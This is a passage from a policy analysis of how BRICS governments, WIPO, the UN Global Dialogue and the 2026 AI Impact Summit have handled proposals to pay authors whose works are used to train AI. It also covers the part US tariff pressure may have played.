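India also announced a voluntary pilot register of artists. It is meant to promote exchanges and help artists find work, but it could also help collecting societies locate the artists they need to pay. It would be only a start, because a society also needs to know who owns each work.

### The New Delhi Declaration

The BRICS leaders adopted their next general declaration in New Delhi on 12 September 2026. Their agreement was notable after the failures earlier in the year. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that no member had objected, according to Webindia123's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration calls for stronger people-to-people ties* (2026).

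*BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the leaders recognised AI's "immense opportunities to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all". This theme had already appeared in the foreign ministers' document in May and in the Rio AI statement, whose first sentence describes AI as a "milestone opportunity" for development. The leaders also encouraged the "safe, ethical and human-centred" use of AI in education. They welcomed an Indian initiative on academic cooperation over traditional and indigenous knowledge, which could be relevant to AI datasets, though its stated purpose is research and teaching.

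News summaries are an unreliable source for what a declaration contains on copyright. Cardoso and D'Auria both left payment out of their accounts of the Rio AI statement, although the statement included it. The emphasis on growth and access in New Delhi therefore suggests what the leaders and the press thought important, but not whether the leaders dropped the call for payment.

*BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026*, published in full by El Ciudadano (2026), opens by praising a "practical, actionable" year under India's chairmanship, in which officials, experts and others held more than four hundred meetings in thirty cities. Probably few of those meetings dealt with authors' pay. Members also made other AI proposals. Xi Jinping promoted his open AI community at the summit, and South Africa proposed independent scientific evaluation of AI.

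### Proposals at WIPO and the UN

An international rule on paying authors would naturally be made at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency that administers most copyright treaties. In late 2025 Indonesia, a BRICS member, proposed a binding international instrument on royalties in the digital environment to WIPO's copyright committee. It acted in its own name, not on behalf of BRICS.

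Indonesia was responding largely to how online platforms pay for music and other works across borders. That is an easier problem than paying for AI training data. A streaming service records that a listener in Lisbon played a song from Jakarta, so the difficulty is getting the correct sum to the songwriter, but the developer of a language model usually cannot tell which of a billion texts helped it answer a question. A treaty on digital royalties could still help, for instance by requiring platforms to open their accounts to foreign auditors, and governments might later extend the same duties to AI companies.

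Agreement at WIPO would take a long time, too long for authors who are losing work now. WIPO's members normally proceed by consensus, and they include the United States and Japan, whose laws give AI developers more freedom to copy than most BRICS laws do. The copyright committee took up a treaty on broadcasters' rights in 1998 and was still discussing it when Indonesia made its proposal. A treaty on patents and genetic resources, which many developing countries wanted, was adopted in 2024, 25 years after Colombia first proposed it.

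The other forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with a scientific panel on AI, and scheduled its first session for July 2026 in Geneva. The BRICS foreign ministers welcomed the Dialogue and the panel in their September 2025 statement. The Dialogue fits Lula's request in Rio for a discussion of AI under the UN in which poorer countries take part.

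The Dialogue suits the demand for payment less well. The General Assembly gave it a broad list of subjects, including safe AI systems, gaps in capacity between countries, human rights, and open-source software and data. Copyright is not on the list, although a delegate could raise it under AI's economic and cultural implications. The Dialogue is also a forum for governments and others to exchange views and cannot make rules, so even a united BRICS position would be recorded in a summary without placing any legal duty on companies such as OpenAI.

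### The AI Impact Summit

In February 2026 India hosted a much larger AI summit, the latest in a series that Britain began in 2023. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) is a useful comparison because rich and poor countries both endorsed it. The published list has 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. It includes nine of the ten undisputed BRICS members, as well as Saudi Arabia, the United States and Britain. South Africa is missing, but Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a total of 91 endorsers, so at least two more probably joined later.

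The text does not mention copyright, licences or paying the people whose works train AI. The section closest to the concerns of the Rio statement is on "democratizing AI resources". In it, the participants recognise the importance of making such resources cheaper and easier to obtain, and take note of a charter on this, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. The text is about three pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

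India's public consultation on its mandatory licence had closed less than two weeks before it hosted the summit. The summit declaration contains no trace of an attempt to include remuneration, and India may not have made one. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration at the previous summit, in Paris, and a clause on paying authors would have given the United States a reason to refuse again.

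BRICS members and Western governments could both endorse access to AI, at least in general terms. The Rio leaders had put access and payment in the same document, but the wider group endorsed only access. This is consistent with payment being the more divisive issue, since a voluntary promise to widen access commits a government to very little.

### Pressure from Washington

On 6 July 2025, the day BRICS leaders adopted the AI statement, President Donald Trump threatened on social media to impose an additional 10% tariff on any country that aligned itself with the "Anti-American policies of BRICS". He did not mention AI or explain which policies he meant. The leaders had just criticised tariffs and condemned the strikes on Iran that June, and either is more likely to have prompted the threat than the AI statement's clause about payment.

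Trump later imposed tariffs on Brazil and India, the two countries with payment plans, but the reasons he gave were unrelated to copyright policy. On 9 July he announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. He later exempted many products. India's rate also reached 50% in August, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil.

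The trade investigation of Brazil, which the US Trade Representative opened on 15 July, comes closer to the subject. It covered digital trade and electronic payment services, along with tariffs, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation. The concern about payment services was that Brazil might favour Pix, the instant payment system run by its central bank, over American competitors. It did not involve paying authors. The digital complaints were mainly about platforms' liability for what users post and restrictions on sending personal data abroad.

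The United States wanted stronger protection of intellectual property and accused Brazil of tolerating counterfeit goods and pirated films and music. A Brazilian negotiator could have replied that paying authors for the use of their work in AI training also respected intellectual property, though American technology firms would probably not have welcomed that argument.

Some of Trump's other statements do bear on AI payment rules. In late July 2025, presenting his AI plan, he said companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from. A month later he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations discriminated against American technology companies. A levy on AI revenue would be an obvious target because most of the companies paying it would be American. India's proposal to charge a percentage of global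 revenue would be especially vulnerable.

The United States has also obtained promises on related subjects. In July 2025, Indonesia agreed as part of a tariff deal to give companies certainty that they could transfer personal data to the United States. In October, Malaysia, a BRICS partner, promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American firms. Neither promise concerns copyright, but such promises leave a government less free to charge AI companies or to keep its citizens' data in the country.

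BRICS governments have responded to the tariffs mostly as a trade issue. Lula called an online leaders' meeting about them in September 2025. Later that month the foreign ministers objected to trade measures "used as a means of coercion", and the leaders criticised tariffs again in paragraph 21 of the New Delhi Declaration (in the Chinese text issued by Xinhua). None of this shows that American pressure kept payment out of a BRICS text. The foreign ministers left it out of their New York document, but they defied Washington on several other matters in the same document.

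American industry is also divided. Technology companies want free use of works for training, while publishers, record labels and film studios want to license theirs. Brazil's bill could offend both groups, because it would charge American AI companies while its reciprocity rule would deny payment to most American authors.
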